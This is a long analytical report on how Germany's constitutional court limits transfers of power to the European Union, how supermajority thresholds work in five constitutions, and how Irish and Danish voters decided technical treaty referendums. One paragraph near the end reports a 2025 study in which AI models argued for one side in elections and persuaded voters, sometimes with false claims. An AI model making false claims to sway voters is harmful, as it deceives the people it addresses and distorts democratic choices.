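A parliament could keep its formal independence and still have little left to decide. The court therefore held in paragraph 249 that member states must retain enough room to shape economic, cultural and social conditions. In paragraphs 252 to 260 it named five fields it considered especially important for a democracy's ability to govern itself, though it declined in paragraph 248 to specify a fixed amount or types of power that a state must keep.

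| Field | What Germany must keep | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law (paragraph 253) | Substantial freedom to decide what is punishable and how severely; common European rules only for specific cross-border matters | Views on guilt and a fair trial depend on culture, language and public debate |
| Use of force (254–255) | The Bundestag's consent to each deployment of the armed forces abroad | Deployments endanger soldiers and others, and can entangle the country in a conflict |
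| Budget (256) | Overall responsibility for revenue, spending and borrowing | The Bundestag must answer to voters for the total burden it places on them |
| Social policy (257–259) | The fundamental decisions, and primary responsibility for a minimum standard of living | The state owes this minimum partly because of human dignity, and how to provide it is a political choice |
| Culture (260) | Primary responsibility for schools, family law, language and the status of religious communities | These decisions rest on a community's own history and beliefs |

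The protection varies in strength across the five fields. European integration cannot remove the requirement that the Bundestag consent to military deployments, although Germany may join multinational commands and buy weapons jointly with its partners. The Union may harmonise some criminal law rules under narrow conditions. The budget rule allows obligations that cost money, as long as the Bundestag keeps enough freedom to decide overall revenue and expenditure.

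Two arguments support the list. The first is that imprisonment, war and taxation are among the heaviest burdens a government can impose, so those who decide on them should have to face the voters. The second, in paragraphs 250 and 251, is that elections work only where citizens can follow a debate and know whom to blame, and the court observed that public debate still took place mostly within national and linguistic boundaries. This second argument is the main one for including schools and family law. It depends on facts that could change, for instance if Europeans came to follow the same news and vote for the same parties.

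The Lisbon Treaty passed this test because, in the court's view, the Bundestag kept sufficiently important tasks and powers. The Union did not have to be as democratic as a state so long as it had less power than one. But under paragraphs 262 to 264, the Union's democratic legitimacy must grow with its powers. If it does not, Germany would, in an extreme case, have to stop taking part in the Union.

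### Two separate reviews

Germany approves a treaty once, but the Union makes law under it every week. In paragraphs 240 and 241, the court therefore set out two ways to examine how the Union uses its powers after ratification.

Ultra vires review (Latin for "beyond the powers") tests whether a European institution has stayed within the powers that the member states conferred. Identity review tests whether a European act violates Germany's constitutional identity, which the court equates with the principles that Article 79(3) protects. An act can fail one test and pass the other. If the European Commission fixed the price of a bus ticket in Hamburg without any basis in the treaties, it would act ultra vires but would be very unlikely to endanger German democracy. If all member states amended the treaties to let the Union set the overall level of German taxes, the Union would act within its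 conferred powers when it set them but would violate constitutional identity. The member states could authorize the bus fare decision by conferring the missing power, but no treaty or constitutional amendment could make the tax decision compatible with Germany's constitutional identity.

An act that fails either test does not apply in Germany, though it may remain valid elsewhere. Only the Federal Constitutional Court may decide that an act fails, so ordinary judges and civil servants cannot disregard European law on these grounds. Complainants can seek ultra vires review only after failing to get legal protection at the European level.

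Grimm notes that ultra vires review is more likely than constitutional identity review to cause conflict with the Union's Court of Justice. German judges have to interpret the European treaties to decide whether the Union has exceeded its powers, and the Court of Justice claims the final say on what those treaties mean. The limits of constitutional identity come from the Basic Law, which German judges interpret anyway.

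Bieber (2009), in *‘An Association of Sovereign States’*, objects that the Union cannot work if national courts claim the last word on its law. This is a serious practical objection, since a rule that applied in only some member states would no longer be a common rule. Bieber adds that the treaties already let a national court refer a question to the Court of Justice, which the German judges did not consider doing. The German court's answer is that European law applies in Germany only because a German statute gives it effect, and that this statute could not authorise more than the Basic Law allows. Each position is consistent given its starting point, so neither side can refute the other by legal argument alone.

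### Whether the list is arbitrary

The court's list of five fields has attracted the most criticism. The court says these fields have always been central to a state's ability to govern itself. Schönberger argues that the power to issue money surely meets that test, and that the court left it out because Germany had already given it up. He thinks the judges named nearly all the fields in which the member states still had most of the power. Bieber likewise notes that the list avoids any conflict with the Union's existing competences.

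Halberstam and Möllers dispute the history in more detail. International treaties dealt with religion when the modern idea of sovereignty was emerging, and many writers saw the welfare state as the beginning of sovereignty's end. The list also omits private law, although the Civil Code was the central codification of the new German nation state. They conclude that the court recycled the "leftovers of European integration" as necessary elements of statehood. They also suspect that it chose the fields to fit the bridging clauses, which let governments give up national vetoes without a new treaty. In their view, these clauses were the only part of the case where the court could intervene without bringing down the treaty. Their evidence does not fully support this suspicion. The bridging clauses they cite for particular fields include some environmental measures, which are not on the court's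 list, and none concerns schools or religion.

The critics are right about the history, as the omission of monetary policy alone shows. The court did not explain that omission, but it could have defended it. Germany's central bank was already independent of parliament, so moving monetary policy to the European Central Bank took less from voters than moving taxation would. But this defence replaces the appeal to tradition with a test of how much power a transfer takes from elected politicians. By that test, the budget and the use of force have a strong claim to protection, while much of family law has a weaker one.

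Grimm also finds the reasoning behind the list unclear, but he reads it as less of a threat. The court did not forbid the Union to legislate in these fields or say what would follow if it became heavily involved in them. He takes the list as a warning that a transfer in these fields may endanger a member state's identity. This reading fits paragraph 248 well. It makes the list less arbitrary, but also less useful to a government that wants to know which treaties it may sign.

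The critics' other main charge is that the court enlarged its own power. Schönberger observes that the court had never struck down a constitutional amendment and had always read the eternity clause narrowly, as a last defence against dictatorship. In the Lisbon judgment it applied the clause to questions such as how the Union distributes legislative powers. He asks why two-thirds majorities in both chambers should be unable to transfer some powers over nationality or tax, even if every member state agrees, when nobody can foresee what circumstances might require such a transfer. Bieber finds it ironic that the court took so much freedom of choice away from parliament in the name of democracy.

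Grimm, a former judge of the court, replies that the danger was real, because the European Commission and the Court of Justice had changed the Union's direction considerably by interpreting the treaties, without any decision by the member states or the Union's own political bodies. Parliaments find it hard to resist losing power this way because no single step gives them an occasion to vote. He thinks only the highest national courts can counterbalance this. His worry resembles the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, although the institutions that gain power in his account consist of people.

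His reply justifies ultra vires review better than it justifies the list, because ultra vires review protects parliament's decision by stopping the Union from taking powers nobody gave it. A court needs a stronger reason to override parliament's decision by forbidding it to give a power away.

### Binding later generations

The eternity clause also raises a question much older than the Union, which is why one generation's decision should restrict later ones. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not encumber it for the next. He calculated from mortality tables that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The question is especially awkward for the Basic Law because the court attributed the eternity clause to the constituent power of the German people, who never voted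 on the text. The parliaments of most of the western Länder approved it in 1949, and East Germany's parliament voted to join in 1990, so a few hundred politicians made a decision that restricts voters born decades later.

The usual reply is that the clause protects the power of later generations to choose. A majority that abolishes elections deprives every later majority of the chance to restore them, so a rule against abolishing elections leaves future voters freer. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* that nobody can use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would give up the freedom that justified letting him decide. The court's account of democracy supports this reply, since the court recalled in paragraph 270 that majorities must be able to change at any time and that an opposition must be free to organise.

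This is a good answer for elections, free speech and a lawful opposition. It is weaker for other things the clause protects. A later generation that abolished the Länder could still vote, and could bring them back. National statehood is a harder case, because citizens of a democratic European federation would keep their votes, but as a minority within a much larger electorate, and Germans could not undo the merger on their own. The court's emphasis on irrevocability in paragraph 228 is therefore the best part of its argument about the federal state. It gives a reason to ask the people directly, but not to prevent them from agreeing.

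Article 146 is meant to leave them that freedom, and it makes the eternity clause less permanent than its name suggests. But the Basic Law sets out no procedure for adopting a new constitution, so it is unclear who could call such a vote. In paragraph 217, the court also left open whether the people would have to respect the protected principles when adopting a new constitution. Halberstam and Möllers take this as a sign that the court wants to review even the constituent power. If it did, a later generation would have no lawful way to disagree with the court about what the principles require.

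### The doctrine since 2009

The court soon made ultra vires review harder to use. Its 2010 *Honeywell* decision limited such review to cases where the Union has manifestly exceeded its powers and significantly shifted the balance of competences against the member states, and where the Court of Justice has had a chance to rule first. In 2012 the German court let Germany ratify the treaty on the European Stability Mechanism, which Pringle was challenging in Ireland, on condition that Germany's liability could not exceed €190 billion without its consent. An individual first won a case through identity review in 2015, when the court stopped a man's extradition to Italy, where he had been convicted in his absence. It held that punishing someone without properly establishing his guilt would violate human dignity.

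The German court's sharpest conflict with the Court of Justice came on 5 May 2020, over the European Central Bank's purchase of about €2 trillion in government bonds. The bank had bought the bonds to raise inflation, and the Court of Justice had approved the programme in 2018. By seven votes to one, the German court held that the bank had not shown that it had weighed its inflation aim against the effects on savers, house prices and public finances. It also held that the Court of Justice had reviewed the programme too loosely, which made that court's judgment itself ultra vires (beyond its powers) and not binding on Germany. But it found no violation of constitutional identity, because the programme left the Bundestag with overall responsibility for the budget.

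The practical consequences were modest. The ruling required Germany's central bank to leave the programme after three months unless the European Central Bank (ECB) provided a justification. The ECB supplied documents, the Bundestag declared them sufficient, and in 2021 the German court refused to order anything further. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany over the ruling and closed them in December 2021, after the German government formally recognised the primacy of European law.

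In December 2022 the court rejected complaints against the Union's €750 billion pandemic recovery fund, which the Union financed by borrowing. It had serious doubts about parts of the legal basis but did not find that the Union had manifestly exceeded its powers. In 2024 it dismissed a challenge to a European rule requiring a minimum share of the vote for seats in the European Parliament, because the applicants had not adequately explained how the rule exceeded the Union's powers or affected constitutional identity.

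## How supermajority thresholds work

Germany's eternity clause forbids only a few transfers of powers. Parliament can approve the others, but most new transfers need a supermajority. Denmark, Norway, Poland and the Czech Republic have similar rules, requiring majorities of between three fifths and five sixths. How hard these majorities are to reach depends partly on their size and partly on whether the constitution counts all members of the chamber or only those present.

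### Five constitutions

| Provision | Trigger | Share and quorum | Votes needed | If the vote falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, section 20 | A statute delegates constitutional powers to an international authority | Five sixths of all members | 150 of 179 | Referendum, if the bill has an ordinary majority and the government maintains it |
| Norway, section 115 | An international organisation gains state powers in a defined field | Three quarters of the votes, with two thirds of members present | 85 to 127 of 169, depending on attendance | No transfer |
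| Germany, Articles 23(1) and 79(2) | A transfer to the European Union, or a body closely tied to it, changes or supplements the content of the Basic Law | Two thirds of all Bundestag members and of all Bundesrat votes | 420 of 630; Bundesrat 46 of 69 | The statute is void |
| Poland, Article 90 | A treaty delegates competences of state organs to an international body | Two thirds of the votes in each chamber, with half the members present | 154 to 307 of 460; Senate 34 to 67 of 100 | No consent by parliament; a referendum is an alternative route |
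| Czech Republic, Articles 10a and 39(4) | A treaty transfers powers of Czech authorities to an international body | Three fifths of all deputies and of the senators present | 120 of 200; Senate 17 to 49 of 81 | No ratification |

Germany and Poland both require a two-thirds majority, but the German rule is much stricter because it counts all members of the Bundestag, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. In the Sejm, Poland's lower house, 154 votes, about a third of the chamber, are enough if only half the members attend. Norway requires three quarters, but when attendance is low, 85 votes can be enough, a bare majority of its parliament, the Storting. However, attendance is usually high for votes on important treaties. In 1992 the Storting approved the agreement that brought Norway into the European Union's internal market by 130 votes to 35, when 124 would have been enough.

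The consequences of missing a supermajority vary by country. Section 20 of Denmark's constitution, reproduced in Legislationline's *Constitutional Act of Denmark* (1953), lets the government put a bill to a referendum if it wins an ordinary majority in parliament but not five sixths. The bill is then defeated only if the votes against it are a majority of those cast and come from at least 30 per cent of the electorate. In 1992 the Danish parliament, the Folketing, approved the Maastricht Treaty by 130 votes to 25, which was 20 votes short of the threshold, and voters then narrowly rejected the treaty. The Danish threshold therefore determines whether parliament can act without a referendum. It could not do so in 2014, when Denmark joined Europe's new patent court.

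Poland offers a referendum from the start as an alternative to a two-thirds vote in parliament. The Sejm chooses between the two procedures by an absolute majority, so a government without two thirds can turn to the voters, though the result binds only if more than half of them vote. The Czech Republic needs a special constitutional act before it can hold such a referendum, and its parliament passed one in 2002 for the vote on joining the European Union.

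An amendment to Norway's constitution needs two thirds of the votes, but the Storting cannot adopt it until after the next election. Section 115 requires a larger majority for transferring powers but does not require waiting for an election, so the Storting can act quickly if enough members agree.

A government that lacks the votes to meet any of these thresholds has a reason to argue that the threshold does not apply. Denmark ratified the Lisbon Treaty with an ordinary majority because the government concluded that the treaty transferred no powers within the meaning of section 20. The Danish Supreme Court accepted this in the 2013 case discussed in *The Danish Lisbon Judgment*. In the same year, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal let parliament approve the treaty change behind the European Stability Mechanism by simple majority. Norway has an unwritten exception for minor transfers. The effect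 of a threshold therefore depends largely on who decides whether something is a transfer.

### The patent court and the missing members

In a dispute over the Unified Patent Court, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide both what counts as a transfer and how to count the votes. The Unified Patent Court is a common court for patent disputes in the EU member states that have joined it. If rivals infringed a company's patent in Germany, France and Italy, the company used to have to sue in each country. The new court can decide the whole dispute at once, and its judgments are enforceable in every participating state. The agreement that created the court gives it exclusive jurisdiction over a long list of disputes, subject to a seven-year transitional period.

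The Bundestag approved the agreement unanimously on 10 March 2017. About 35 members were present, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 13 February 2020* (2020). Two thirds of the chamber's roughly 630 members would have been about 420. Nobody asked to check whether enough members were present, and the president of the Bundestag did not declare that the bill had received a qualified majority. Ingve Stjerna, a lawyer from Düsseldorf, filed a complaint three weeks later, and the Federal President agreed not to sign the statute until the court had ruled.

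The court held that Article 23 applied even though the agreement was a separate treaty outside European Union law, because governments had created the patent court as a substitute for a Union court that could not get the necessary votes. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, governments could avoid the threshold by setting up bodies outside the Union to do the same work. They also held that taking disputes away from German courts changed the content of the Basic Law, which assigns judicial power to those courts. The bill had therefore needed the votes of two thirds of all members, and the statute was void.

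The court also reasoned that a transfer should need as many votes as a constitutional amendment because a later parliament with enough votes can reverse an amendment but usually cannot take back a transferred power on its own. An ordinary majority is enough, however, when an earlier statute passed by a two-thirds majority already provides for the transfer in sufficient detail.

Three of the eight judges dissented. They thought the two-thirds rule governed parliament's own procedure and did not give each voter a right to sue. The Bundestag had approved the agreement willingly and could repair the defect by voting again. The dissenters argued that "decision-making with narrow majorities must also be possible in a democracy", and they expected parliament to start seeking a two-thirds majority for nearly every transfer as a precaution, much as Irish governments hold referendums they may not need.

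The dissenters were right that the mistake was easy to repair. The Bundestag approved the agreement again on 26 November 2020 by 571 votes to 73, with three abstentions; it needed 473 votes in favour (Taylor Wessing, *Second life of the UPC*, 2020). The Bundesrat agreed unanimously on 18 December (Allen & Overy, *German Federal Constitutional Court paves the way for the UPC*). Opponents filed new complaints the same day, but in June 2021 the Constitutional Court refused to block ratification while it considered them, and the patent court opened two years later.

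Some members resented having to vote twice. In the debate, recorded in the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020), the Social Democrat Nina Scheer blamed the right-wing party AfD for exploiting a night-time vote that few members had attended, although Stjerna had brought the complaint and the AfD had no seats in the Bundestag in March 2017. She argued more convincingly that the parties supporting the agreement had always had enough seats. A rule that counts members is still useful in such a case because it forces them to attend and take responsibility for the decision, whereas in 2017 about 35 members approved the loss of part of the German courts' jurisdiction on behalf of the rest.

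### When a higher bar reduces mistakes

Parliaments pass most laws by simple majority, and there is a mathematical argument for doing so. In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

- It always gives a result, which may be a tie.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats both options alike.
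- If the options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option wins.

The proof is short. If all voters count alike, only the number of votes on each side matters. If the options also count alike, equal numbers must produce a tie, and under the last condition, one extra vote then breaks the tie.

A supermajority rule breaks the third condition because keeping the power takes fewer votes than transferring it. May's theorem is about fairness and doesn't assume that either option is correct. But treating the options alike also makes sense as a way to avoid mistakes if good and bad proposals are equally likely and approving a bad transfer does as much harm as refusing a good one.

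Suppose a nine-member committee votes on a transfer that is equally likely to be good or bad for the country. Each member judges correctly 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If five votes are enough, the committee approves 73.3 per cent of good transfers and 26.7 per cent of bad ones. If it needs six, it approves 48.3 per cent of good transfers and 9.9 per cent of bad ones.

The higher bar changes the result only when the vote would be five to four. This happens with 25.1 per cent of good transfers and 16.7 per cent of bad ones, so the committee loses three good transfers for every two bad ones it stops. The change therefore pays only if a wrong approval costs more than 1.5 times as much as a wrong refusal. The same calculation works for each further step:

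| Votes needed | Good transfers approved | Bad transfers approved | Cost ratio above which this bar beats the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.3% | 26.7% | n/a |
| 6 | 48.3% | 9.9% | 1.5 |
| 7 | 23.2% | 2.5% | 3.4 |
| 8 | 7.1% | 0.4% | 7.6 |
| 9 | 1.0% | 0.03% | 17.1 |

The ratios also depend on what share of the proposals reaching the committee are bad. If two in three were bad, the break-even ratio for moving from five votes to six would fall from 1.5 to 0.75, so the move would be worthwhile even if a wrong approval did slightly less harm than a wrong refusal.

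A ratio above 1.5 is plausible for many transfers, because a parliament that wrongly refuses one can vote again. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in June 1992 and approved it in May 1993, after their government had negotiated four exemptions. The refusal delayed approval by less than a year and got Denmark better terms, whereas a wrong approval could have bound the country for decades. Delay can do more harm in other cases, for example when a state needs emergency help or when its partners go ahead without it.

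The example cannot justify the actual thresholds, though. If the 179 members of the Folketing judged independently and were each right 60 per cent of the time, a good transfer would receive about 107 votes on average and would practically never reach 150. A simple majority would already be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Real members mostly vote with their parties, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a large majority is weaker evidence than it would be if they judged independently. A high threshold makes more sense here because it usually requires agreement between parties that judged the proposal separately.

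Voters and parties also disagree about what they want, and then there may be no correct answer to find. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made a different case for high thresholds in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). As the required share rises, a decision is less likely to harm people who did not agree to it, but bargaining takes longer and holdouts can demand more. They argue that the best threshold minimises the total loss from harmful decisions and from bargaining. This supports a high threshold for permanent transfers that could badly hurt the losing side, but it does not show whether that threshold should be, for example, three quarters or five sixths.

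### Strategic voting

The calculation for the committee assumed that everyone votes according to their own judgment. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that a demanding voting rule can give people a reason to vote against their own judgment. They studied juries, but the argument also applies to the committee of nine.

Suppose the committee must be unanimous and one member thinks the transfer is bad. Her vote changes the outcome only if the other eight all vote for it. If they are voting honestly, eight judgments in favour and one against make the transfer about 17 times as likely to be good as bad. So she should vote yes against her own judgment, unless a wrong approval would do more than 17 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. But the other members can reason in the same way, and then their votes no longer show what they think. Feddersen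 and Pesendorfer found that a unanimous jury could convict more innocent people than one deciding by simple majority, and that enlarging the jury did not solve the problem.

None of the five constitutions requires unanimity, and the problem disappears at a well-chosen threshold. If the committee needs six votes, a doubtful member's vote matters only when five of the others are in favour and three against. Counting her own doubt, the judgments are five to four in favour, so the transfer is 1.5 times as likely to be good as bad. If a wrong approval does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, she should vote no, which is also her honest vote. A member who thinks the transfer is good should vote yes as long as a wrong approval does less than about 3.4 times as much harm. Between these two figures, everyone does best by voting honestly. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks published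 the general result in 1996: honest voting is rational only if the threshold suits the relative harm of the two errors. The objection therefore applies to thresholds that are set too high, not to supermajorities in general.

Members of parliament can also share what they know before they vote. Peter Coughlan argued in 2000 that jurors who want the same outcome would do so honestly, which restores much of the case for unanimity. Sharing information helps less in a parliament, where the parties often want different outcomes. An opposition party may vote against a treaty it favours to win concessions on something else from a government that needs its votes.

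### Minority vetoes and the status quo

In *Counting the Many* (2013), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects to supermajority rules on democratic grounds, arguing that they fail to give citizens' judgments equal weight. Under a two-thirds rule, one vote against a proposal cancels two votes for it, and under Denmark's rule it cancels five. Such rules give a veto to any group with enough seats, which may well be a powerful one that benefits from existing arrangements, although supporters often say the rules protect minorities. A vulnerable minority with five seats in the Folketing could not stop parliament from transferring a power, because that takes thirty members.

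A veto over transfers does less damage than a veto over ordinary laws, because the majority keeps the power and can keep using it. A Danish majority that cannot transfer banking supervision can still regulate Danish banks. The Danish government can also put a blocked transfer to a referendum, which weakens the veto. In Germany, more than a third of the Bundestag can block a transfer that needs two thirds, and voters cannot override it, so Schwartzberg's objection is stronger there.

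She also objects that supermajority rules favour the status quo, whether or not it deserves protection. With treaties this bias is partly deliberate. Under section 19 of the Danish constitution, the government needs only the ordinary consent of the Folketing to withdraw from a treaty that the Folketing approved, so taking a power back requires fewer votes than transferring it. That is reasonable for decisions that are hard to reverse, provided the state keeps its power if nobody acts. But when a ministry gradually moves its decisions to an AI system, the transfer continues unless somebody stops it. A supermajority requirement would help only if another rule first forced the government to put the transfer to a vote. If parliament needed a two-thirds majority to stop the transfer, the same bias would protect it.

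Schwartzberg prefers to slow down important decisions while still letting a majority make them, for example by requiring time for deliberation and a second vote. Norway does something similar by making constitutional amendments wait for an election. Delay suits transfers whose effects become clearer within a year or two, and it gives no minority a permanent veto. But a government with a disciplined majority will usually win both votes if there is no election between them.

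## Whether voters can decide technical transfers

Denmark puts a transfer to its voters when the government cannot get the support of five sixths of parliament, and Ireland does so whenever the constitution does not already allow the transfer. Voters then have to judge a text that specialists spent years negotiating. The Treaty of Lisbon was especially hard to follow because it mostly amended two older treaties. Irish voters voted twice on Lisbon and twice on the earlier Treaty of Nice, and they rejected each treaty the first time and approved it the second. Researchers surveyed them repeatedly, so these four referendums provide some of the best evidence on how people decide such questions.

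### Nice and Lisbon

The Treaty of Nice changed the Union's institutions and voting rules so that it could admit new members, most of them from central and eastern Europe. The Irish Times' *Voting for Europe* gives these results for the two treaties:

| Referendum | Turnout | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, June 2001 | 34.8% | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Nice, October 2002 | 49.5% | 62.9% | 37.1% |
| Lisbon, June 2008 | 53% | 46.6% | 53.4% |
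| Lisbon, October 2009 | 58% | 67.1% | 32.9% |

The two reversals happened in different ways. The No side received about 529,000 votes on Nice in 2001 and, according to IFES, an organisation that collects election results, about 535,000 in 2002. The Yes vote doubled from about 453,000 to 906,000, so the treaty passed mainly because its supporters turned out. On Lisbon, the No vote fell from about 862,000 to 595,000 while turnout rose slightly. Many people must therefore have changed their minds.

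Voters faced a slightly different proposal the second time. In 2002 the constitutional amendment also barred Ireland from joining a common European defence without another referendum. For the 2009 vote, the text of the Lisbon Treaty stayed the same, as the Electoral Commission notes, but the other governments gave Ireland guarantees on tax, neutrality and abortion, and agreed that every country would keep a member of the European Commission.

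### What the voters knew

In *Attitudes and behaviour of the Irish electorate in the first referendum*, Sinnott (2002) analysed a survey of 1,245 adults from late summer 2001. About 92 per cent knew when euro notes and coins would arrive. But 63 per cent answered none of three questions about European politics and institutions correctly, and 2 per cent answered all three correctly. Only 8 per cent felt they had understood the Treaty of Nice well by polling day.

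Among No voters, 39 per cent gave a lack of information or understanding as a reason, while 16 per cent mentioned sovereignty and 12 per cent neutrality. Sinnott found that not understanding the issues also made the odds of choosing not to vote about five times as high, holding other factors constant.

The surveys after the first Lisbon vote found much the same. Millward Brown IMS (2008) interviewed 2,101 people for the Irish government in late July, and 42 per cent of No voters cited a lack of knowledge or understanding. The Irish Times' *Failure to inform voters doomed Lisbon* reported that the next most common reasons were domination by large countries (13 per cent) and a bad deal for Ireland (8 per cent). Eurobarometer's *Post-referendum survey in Ireland* (2008), based on 2,000 interviews in the three days after the vote, also found that lack of information was the main reason, but only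 about a quarter of No voters gave it. Some people may have adopted this explanation during the weeks of public discussion between the two surveys.

*Exploring the Irish vote on Lisbon*, which used a separate survey, points out that both polls relied heavily on voters' own explanations. Calling the treaty incomprehensible can be an easy way to justify a vote, and opponents had campaigned with the slogan "If you don't know, vote no". But polling before the vote also linked poor understanding to lower support. According to The Irish Times' *Deeper look at poll illuminates complex reasons for result*, people who felt they had some understanding of the issues favoured Yes by two to one, while only one in ten of those who did not know what the treaty was about intended to vote for it. This does not prove that knowledge made people favour the treaty, since people who like the European Union may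 also read more about it.

A voter who doesn't understand a treaty can sensibly vote No, because this keeps the power at home and the government can explain itself better and ask again. Curtin, in *The Irish “No” to the Lisbon Treaty*, argues that voters were rejecting a deliberately unintelligible treaty, not the European Union as such. Her reading fits Millward Brown IMS's finding that 63 per cent of No voters thought Irish membership of the EU was a good thing.

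False beliefs are harder to defend. People who voted No were far more likely than Yes voters to think that the treaty would bring conscription into a European army or end Irish control over abortion. The treaty did not introduce conscription, and a protocol protected Ireland's abortion law, so some people were voting on measures it did not contain. Elkink and Sinnott (2015), in *Political knowledge and campaign effects in the 2008 Irish referendum*, found that the campaign mainly affected what people thought was in the treaty, not their attitudes towards it.

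### The patent court

Danish voters approved joining the Unified Patent Court on 25 May 2014, with 62.5 per cent voting Yes on a turnout of 55.9 per cent, though few of them can have had a view on how courts should handle patent disputes. In the European Parliament election that day, the Danish People's Party, which opposed the court, came first with 26.6 per cent. Many Danes evidently separated their opinion of the court from their general mood about Europe. However, the result is little evidence of whether they understood the agreement, since many could follow the Social Democrats or the Liberals, the two largest parties in parliament, which both recommended a Yes.

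Ireland signed the Unified Patent Court agreement in 2013 and needs a referendum because the court would take over work that the constitution reserves to Irish judges. The government planned to hold it with the local and European elections on 7 June 2024. In March 2024 voters heavily rejected two unrelated amendments on family and care, and in April the government postponed the patent vote, saying that the public needed more time to discuss it. It gave no new date, and Ireland had apparently still not voted by late 2026. Irish companies can use the court in other countries, but its judgments do not cover Ireland. The delay could mean that the referendum requirement works, because the government did not make a transfer it could not explain. But it also shows that a technical proposal can stall even when nobody has made a serious case against it.

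### Voting as if informed

Voters may not need to understand a proposal if they know who supports it. Political scientists call such information a cue, and the standard evidence that cues are useful comes from California. In November 1988, the state's voters faced five competing ballot measures on car insurance. Insurance prices were high and rising quickly, and the legislature was deadlocked. Campaigners spent over $80 million (Lupia 2004). Insurers backed some of the measures, trial lawyers backed another, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed Proposition 103, which ordered a cut in insurance rates. Only Proposition 103 passed, with 51 per cent of the vote.

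In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) used an exit poll to ask 339 voters in Los Angeles County how they had voted on ballot measures, what they knew about the details, and whether they knew which measures the insurance industry supported. Voters who knew few details but knew the industry's position voted much like those who knew the details, while voters who knew neither voted differently. Lupia argued that a shortcut, such as knowing the industry's position, can replace detailed knowledge. He defended the same view in the Los Angeles Times' *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?*, where he rejected the idea that only voters who know all the facts are competent.

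The study is persuasive about that election, but it was small and could not assign knowledge at random. People who knew the insurers' position may have resembled the well-informed in other ways that affected their vote. The insurers' position was also an unusually helpful guide in this campaign. They clearly wanted to keep rates high, so a driver who wanted cheaper insurance could vote against whatever they supported.

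California's Proposition 7 of 2008 would have required utilities to get half of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Several large environmental groups joined the utilities in opposing it because they thought it was badly drafted. An exit poll suggested that the groups' opposition led some people who wanted more renewable energy to vote No. It is difficult to say whether this misled them or helped them reject a bad law, because that depends on whether the groups were right about the drafting, which the voters could not judge.

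Research on candidate elections also suggests that cues replace only part of the missing knowledge. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels estimated that sitting American presidents or their parties did about five percentage points better than they would have if voters had been fully informed. There would be no gap if cues worked perfectly or individual mistakes cancelled out. Richard Lau and David Redlawsk ran simulated election campaigns and reported in 2001 that shortcuts helped knowledgeable people choose the candidate who suited them best, but tended to worsen the choices of less knowledgeable people.

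Voters had weaker cues on the Lisbon Treaty than on the insurance measures. Nearly all the large Irish parties supported the treaty, so a voter could not easily tell who stood to gain or lose. According to Eurobarometer, 55 per cent of Labour supporters and 49 per cent of Fine Gael supporters voted against their party's advice. About 22 per cent of Yes voters told Millward Brown IMS that they had followed somebody's advice, most often the government's. The government's advice is a useful cue if the government shares the voter's interests, but their interests may differ when powers are being transferred.

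Voters can now also ask an AI system to explain a proposal, and campaigners can use one to persuade them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with AI models that argued for one side in an election. The conversations changed views on candidates more than video advertisements usually do, and had large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. The models persuaded people mainly by presenting facts and evidence, though some of their claims were false. Voters who know little about a treaty are probably at least as open to such persuasion as the participants were, and whether they would then vote as well-informed people do depends on who instructed the system.

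### What the remedies achieve

Ireland has tried to inform its voters through a neutral body since 1998. Until 2001 that body, the Referendum Commission, had to set out the arguments on both sides. In Sinnott's survey only 30 per cent of people found its material on the Treaty of Nice valuable, about as many as found the partisan campaigns valuable, and the material had no detectable effect on turnout. Parliament then removed the duty to present both sides and left the Commission to explain the proposal and encourage people to vote.

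Ireland's Referendum Commission had €5 million for the first Lisbon vote, but barely three weeks to study the treaty, write a 36-page booklet in two languages and have lawyers check it. The Commission's *The Lisbon Treaty* (2008) reports that the share of people who said they understood the subject at least to some extent rose from 20 per cent in April to 44 per cent just before the vote, in polls of 500 people each. The booklet may have helped, but the parties and the media were campaigning at the same time, and there was no comparison group to show what people would have learned without it. The public also remained unclear about the Commission's role. In June, 66 per cent still thought it was supposed to explain the arguments for and against, and 32 per cent thought it was supposed to promote a Yes.

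The Journal reports that 72 per cent of voters said they understood the Lisbon Treaty before the second vote on it. A poll of 500 people in The Irish Times' *Survey shows increased voter understanding of treaty* had already put the figure at 60 per cent in mid-July 2009, less than two weeks after the government set up the new Commission. Much of the improvement therefore came before the Commission's campaign, which was probably most useful for correcting specific errors. For instance, the Commission's chairman told voters that the European Union had no say over Ireland's minimum wage and would gain none under the treaty (The Irish Times' *Increased understanding of treaty*). Ireland now has a permanent Electoral Commission, which at least avoids the delay of creating a new body for each vote.

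A citizens' assembly goes further by giving a group of ordinary people time to study the question before everyone votes. Organisers select members by lot to roughly reflect the population, and the members hear experts and debate over several days or months. Ireland held an assembly before its 2018 abortion referendum and a similar convention, which included politicians, before its 2015 vote on same-sex marriage. Voters approved both changes by wide margins. But an assembly on gender equality also preceded the amendments that voters rejected in March 2024, after the government had departed from the assembly's proposed wording. Ireland has not used an assembly to prepare for a vote on a European treaty.

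Better evidence on technical subjects comes from North America. In 2004 an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia proposed a new and fairly complicated voting system for the province. In the referendum the next year 57.7 per cent supported it, just short of the required 60 per cent. Surveys found that many voters knew little about the proposed system but trusted the assembly and used its recommendation as a cue. In Oregon, small panels of randomly chosen citizens examine some ballot measures and write a one-page statement for all voters. Experiments by John Gastil and colleagues found that people who read these statements knew more about the measures and sometimes changed their views. An assembly thus gives voters a cue from people with no obvious stake in the outcome, though its members still depend on the experts the organisers invite.

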